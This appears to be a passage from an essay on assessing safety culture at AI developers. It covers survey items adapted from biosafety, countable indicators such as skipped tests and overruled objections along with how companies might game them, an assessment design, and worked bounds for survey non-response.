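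| The organisation corrects deficiencies with a sense of urgency | Teams here fix serious weaknesses in a model by the deadline they set. | An assessor can check it against the records |
| Leaders provide the means to carry out safety measures | Safety testers get enough computing power to finish their tests. | Names the resource most likely to run short |
| Leaders monitor whether staff follow approved procedures | Someone outside my team checks that we ran the safety tests we planned. | Few approved procedures exist, but plans do |
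| A procedure exists for telling employees about incidents and near misses | I usually hear about safety incidents here from the company before I read about them in the news. | Asks whether the procedure works |
| Nobody should follow an authorised colleague into a restricted area | People here sometimes use a colleague's login to reach restricted models. | Asks about behaviour instead of principle; agreement counts against the company |

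Two items from the short Nordic questionnaire are worth adding to an AI survey. The item on following safety rules when the schedule is tight can be used almost word for word. The statement that minor accidents are a normal part of daily work needs a new subject, as in "Small failures of our safeguards are a normal part of the job".

CDC's question about reporting needs a new list of lapses. Staff would estimate how likely their colleagues are to report that a model reached a system it should not have, that someone ran a test incorrectly, that a tester left out an awkward result, or that a safeguard failed without consequences, which is the equivalent of a near miss.

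Some laboratory statements have no counterpart:

- *Protective equipment.* Gloves and respirators protect the person who wears them. The software barriers around a model protect everyone else, so a question about whether "I have adequate protection" makes no sense for an engineer.
- *Reporting one's own illness.* A worker's fever can be the first sign of an escape from a laboratory. Nothing about an engineer's health would reveal that a model had escaped its limits.
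- *The Biological Weapons Convention.* The working group asks staff whether they would report violations of this treaty, and no equivalent treaty exists for AI.
- *Waste and contaminated materials.* Old versions of models that nobody deleted are a loose equivalent, rather like the forgotten smallpox samples at NIH. But a model can be copied without leaving a gap on the shelf, so it would be better to write a new question about who keeps copies than to translate the old one.

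Nobody has tested the rewritten statements. An assessor should first ask roughly ten employees to read each one aloud and explain what they think it means. One engineer may take "release" to mean a public launch, while another also counts giving the model to staff. A first survey of several hundred respondents would then be enough to check which statements measure the same aspect of safety culture.

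### Whether a company can install a safety culture

Measuring safety culture is only useful if someone can improve it, and writers on AI disagree about how. In *Safety culture for AI is important*, David Manheim (2023) argues that most other safety measures turn into box-ticking without a safety culture. In his view, companies that don't care about safety will cheat on audits, as car makers cheated on emissions tests, but audits and standards can help people who do care to improve.

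Manheim, whose survey of biosafety officers documented how much goes unreported, also explains why a safety culture is hard to build in AI. People disagree about the risks, and those responsible rarely suffer the harm. Other industries teach safety through routines such as checklists and drills, which in his view do not suit most AI risks. The field took its habits partly from universities, where researchers value openness and seldom think of their work as dangerous, and partly from start-ups that want to move fast. He also thinks AI companies put profit before safety, unlike airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where a safety problem stops everything.

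Two parts of this argument look weaker now. Manheim described most AI risks as rare or in the future, but companies investigating thousands of incidents already have plenty of failures to learn from. The contrast with older industries also gives those industries too much credit. The organisations at Pirbright understood that containment was critical, yet they argued for four years about the cost of drains. His point about who suffers the harm remains strong, and more incidents will not change it.

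*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against trying to install a safety culture, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who objected that engineers treat culture like an operating system. A culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who has power in it. The warning also applies to Manheim's proposal in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, the preprint he was summarising, which appeared three years before *Unsafe at any AUC*.

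The two works also disagree about how unusual AI is. Manheim thinks the industry needs something other than routine to reinforce good habits. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that technology companies already have suitable routines in site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Under this system, managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. Once a service exceeds that limit, its engineers can delay new features. Managers can overrule them, but the company's customs discourage this because someone has to write a review of what happened.

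This example suggests what to measure, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a company loses money when its website goes down. That gives it a financial reason to respect the budget, and it may have no such reason to prevent harm to strangers. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. So besides asking staff whether they can speak up, the survey should include the statement "The last time someone on my team raised a safety concern, it changed what the company did", and an assessor should count how often managers overrode their own rules.

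### Events a company can count

Because AI has no equivalent of an infection, an assessor has to count earlier events, such as times when company staff did not use an available safeguard. Each count below needs a denominator, and a company could manipulate any of them.

| Event | What to count | How a company could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened tests | Share of planned safety tests that staff finished before release | Plan fewer or easier tests | Compare each plan with the previous one |
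| Safeguards switched off | Number of times and total hours | Weaken a filter without switching it off | Take the data from system logs and include changed settings |
| Overdue fixes | Share of serious weaknesses still open at the original deadline | Extend deadlines or downgrade the weakness to "minor" | Keep the first deadline and rating on file |
| Concerns raised and answered | Number raised, share answered within 30 days, share that led to a change | Send quick, empty replies or steer people towards unrecorded chats | Ask the people who raised them |
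| Overruled objections | Releases that went ahead despite a written objection from safety staff | Persuade reviewers not to put objections in writing | Interview reviewers, including some who have left |

These figures are easy to game. Suppose a team has 40 serious weaknesses to fix and ten are past their deadline, so 25% are overdue. If the team extends eight of those deadlines, the figure falls to 5% even though nobody has fixed anything. Similarly, a team that finishes 18 of 20 planned tests scores 90%, while a team that plans only 12 and finishes them all scores 100%.

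Some changes in these figures are legitimate. Engineers may extend a deadline because the fix turned out to be hard, or drop a test because a better one replaced it. The assessor should check a random sample of changes to see who approved each one, when, and whether a release was due that week. Dropped tests are much more suspicious if they cluster in the last few days before launches.

At an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a missing glove in a laboratory is a safeguard that has been switched off. Brundage and colleagues give examples of how a system can become riskier without any change to the model, such as when someone gives it access to a new tool, relaxes a filter, or routes some users' requests differently. Engineers make such changes constantly, usually for good reasons, so a useful count would include only changes to safeguards that the company had named in advance as essential.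 It would also record whether anyone from the safety team had agreed to each change.

OpenAI's new disclosure process could supply figures on concerns raised and answered. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who want to disclose a case but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

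An assessor could ask OpenAI how many cases staff flagged, how many went on each track, how many met the deadline, and how often people appealed. The obvious way to game this process is to put embarrassing cases on the slow track, which has no fixed deadline, so a rising share of slow cases would be a reason to read some of them. A lack of appeals would be as ambiguous as an empty incident log. The process covers only the behaviour of models, so an engineer who saw a colleague skip a test would need a different channel.

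The five counts are harder to game together than any one is alone. A manager who pressures staff to finish every planned test on time may well cause more overdue fixes, because the same engineers do both jobs. An assessor should therefore publish all five separately rather than add them into one figure, which a company could improve by working on the easiest count.

### An assessment from commission to repetition

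An imaginary developer has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 test models for danger, 300 are researchers who build them, and 600 work in product engineering, sales and administration. Its board wants to know about the company's safety culture.

The chief executive should not commission the assessment, because it is partly about the chief executive. The board can hire the assessors and receive the report directly, but directors usually hold shares too, so a government body would be a more independent client. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee compulsory audits of models, security and governance practices, with authority to pause development. Until such oversight exists, the board could agree in advance to send the full report to a regulator. The assessors should include someone who has studied organisations and someone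 who understands how developers train and test models. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction.

*Sampling.* The survey should go to everyone, including contractors. For interviews, a simple random sample of 50 would include only about five safety testers, so the assessors draw 20 testers, 15 researchers and 15 others at random from the staff list. They also invite everyone who left in the past year, because people with strong concerns may already have resigned, which would make the remaining staff's answers too favorable. Former employees may hold grudges, so the assessors report their answers separately.

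*Anonymity.* The anonymous survey by AIWI, a non-profit that works for employee protections in AI, is a precedent. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. The survey does not record IP addresses and stores contact details separately from the answers, and Coventry University's ethics board approved it. These are good protections, but no one can calculate a company's response rate if respondents can leave out their employer.

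An assessor who needs that rate can have an outside firm send each employee a one-time code. The firm keeps a list of who has answered and a separate list of the answers, with nothing linking the two, and reports no result for a group smaller than ten. Managers see neither list. Staff should be able to answer from their own phones, because employees of a technology company know how closely an employer can monitor a work laptop.

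*Comparing teams.* The assessors compare safety testers, researchers and product staff on each statement, after checking that people within each group agree closely enough for the group's average to be meaningful. If researchers think that testers get enough computing power and the testers disagree, either the researchers are unaware of a shortage or the testers want more than they need, and compute records can help the assessors decide which. Product staff often won't know the answers to questions about testing, so the assessors report "don't know" answers separately, as in a laboratory survey.

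*Interviews.* The interviewers ask people from all three groups about the same event, preferably the last release that somebody opposed. They ask who objected, how managers replied, and what happened to the objector's next project. Brundage and colleagues note that staff interviews can reveal a habit, mentioned in no policy, of cutting corners in one area. They also warn auditors against concentrating on a company's best-behaved system. Interviewing only the safety team would be a similar mistake, because the team may have an excellent culture but no influence on the rest of the company.

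*Records.* The assessors list every release from the past year, including staff-only releases, and select all those with a recorded objection plus a random sample. For each one, they read the release checklist, the decision record and any complaints staff escalated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote such documents and what incentives the writers had, since a test report is weaker evidence if its writer's bonus depended on the launch.

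*Publication.* The board and the regulator get the full report. The public gets a shorter version without technical secrets, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend. The public version should include the wording of the questions, the response rate in each group, the five counts, and a description of anything the company refused to show. As in a laboratory, the company may correct only errors of fact. The assessors publish the report themselves on a date fixed before they start.

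A short survey every year and a full assessment every two years would be reasonable, with an extra one after a serious incident. Fast growth makes results harder to compare over time. If the company doubles in size, and 70% of the old staff but 90% of the newcomers agree with a statement, the average rises from 70% to 80% although no one has changed their mind. Asking how long people have worked there, in broad bands, lets the company separate the two groups.

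All this would take the assessors roughly 620 hours: 200 for the 50 interviews including notes, 160 for records, 60 for following up with people who did not answer the survey, and 200 for analysis and writing. That is about five weeks' work for three people, but it would take several months because people are busy and a company's lawyers will want to discuss access to the records.

### A score of 70% with 400 people missing

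Suppose 600 of the 1,000 staff answer the survey and 420 of them, or 70%, agree that they can raise safety concerns without harming their careers. The company would probably announce that 70% of its staff feel able to speak up, but nobody would know whether that was true, because 400 people didn't answer.

The assessor can work out how wrong the figure could be without making any assumptions about those 400. If all of them would have disagreed, the true share is 420 out of 1,000, or 42%. If all of them would have agreed, it is 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. In general, if a share r of staff respond and a share p of the respondents agree:

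lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two is always 1 − r, the share of staff who did not respond. Here it is 40 percentage points, and it would be the same at a company ten times as large with the same 60% response rate. The usual margin of error, about four points for 600 people, does not apply because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample, and these 600 people chose to respond.

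The bounds also show when a survey has too few respondents to confirm that a target was met. The Future of Life Institute considers it best practice for at least 70% of staff to agree with a similar statement in an anonymous survey. If only 60% of staff respond, the survey cannot prove that 70% of all staff agree, even if every respondent does.

Both extremes are unlikely, but the direction of the error is hard to guess. The true figure could be lower than 70% if frightened people avoid the survey because they doubt it is anonymous, or higher if contented people don't bother to respond.

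Splitting the results by group can reveal more than the total does:

| Group | Staff | Answered | Agreed | Share of respondents | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testers | 100 | 90 | 36 | 40% | 36% to 46% |
| Researchers | 300 | 180 | 126 | 70% | 42% to 82% |
| Product and other staff | 600 | 330 | 258 | 78% | 43% to 88% |
| All staff | 1,000 | 600 | 420 | 70% | 42% to 82% |

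Most of the safety testers do not think they can raise concerns safely, and enough of them answered that this is true whatever the ten missing testers believe. This is the most important result in the survey, and it does not show up in the company-wide 70%. The ranges for testers and researchers overlap, so the survey does not strictly prove that testers are more afraid than researchers.

A second source of evidence can narrow the range for the whole company. The assessors draw 60 names at random from the 400 people who did not answer, and the outside firm telephones them with that one question. Fifty talk, and 20 of those agree. The ten who refuse could change the result, so the share among non-respondents is somewhere between 20 out of 60 (33%) and 30 out of 60 (50%). For the company as a whole, that gives:

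42% + 40% × 33% = 55%

42% + 40% × 50% = 62%

Because the 60 were a random sample, the estimate is now subject to chance, which widens the range to about 51% to 67%. The 60 telephone calls have cut the uncertainty from 40 points to 16, and the company probably misses the 70% mark it seemed to have reached. The remaining error probably makes the company look better than it is, since people are likely to be less frank with a caller who knows their name than on an anonymous form.

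Assessors can use the telephone calls to estimate how many people are afraid to speak up, but they need records to judge whether the fear is justified. Suppose that 30 people raised written safety concerns in the previous year, and that nine of them have since left the company, compared with 10% of other staff. At that 10% rate, about three of the 30 would have left, and nine or more would leave by chance only about once in 500 times. The difference could be due to retaliation, or unhappy people may be more likely both to complain and to resign. To tell which, the assessors would have to contact the nine and compare their appraisals from before and after they spoke up.

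If the records had instead shown that the 30 people stayed and that many of their objections led to changes, the testers' fear would look more like a failure of communication. Managers could then help immediately by telling staff what happened to past concerns. They could not have known from a survey alone whether to do this or to stop punishing people.

### Coached answers and good publicity

Companies may coach their staff before the survey. A manager could tell a team that a bad result would hurt the share price, or remind everyone of the reporting policy the week before. The assessors can reduce coaching by choosing the survey week themselves, giving little notice, and varying some of the statements from year to year. They can also ask staff whether anyone suggested how to answer. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

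Specific questions are the best protection against coached answers. A five-minute briefing can teach staff to agree that the company values safety, but it is much harder to coach 600 people on whether a colleague finished a particular test in March. If answers to the general statements rise by 15 points in a year while answers about actual events stay the same and the five counts do not improve, staff have probably learned what to say. However, attitudes may change before behaviour does, so the assessors should check whether the next year's counts improve.

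These checks work less well against bias that arises without coaching. Employees who own shares know what is good for the company, and many will lean towards favourable answers on their own. An anonymous survey removes the fear of retaliation but not this motive. The assessors could ask respondents roughly how much of their wealth is in company shares and compare the answers of those with a lot and those with little. This comparison would be imperfect because long-serving employees would usually own the most, and they may differ from newcomers in other ways. The counts from system logs are the only evidence in the assessment that does not depend on what shareholders choose to say.

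Sceptics also expect companies to use good scores as publicity. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt the outward signs of safety without reducing any risk, and quotes an older description of some audits as "expensive but meaningless rituals". If a company with a poor safety culture announced a high score, the public would be worse informed than if there had been no survey. Manheim similarly thinks that audits help most at companies that already care about safety, but that they could make a lack of safety widely known in the near term.

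The assessors can make a score less useful as advertising. They can refuse to award an overall grade that the company could put in a press release. Their contract can require the company to give the response rate and possible range with any percentage it quotes (for example, "between 42% and 82% of our staff can speak up"). The contract should also commit the company to publication before anyone knows the results, because otherwise only the companies with good scores will publish, and readers will have no way to tell how many assessments went unpublished.

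A company can still decline an assessment, or decline a second one after a bad first report. Publishing the date agreed for the next assessment in the first report would at least make a withdrawal visible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about culture could lapse after two years, or sooner if the company doubles in size, replaces its chief executive or dissolves its safety team.
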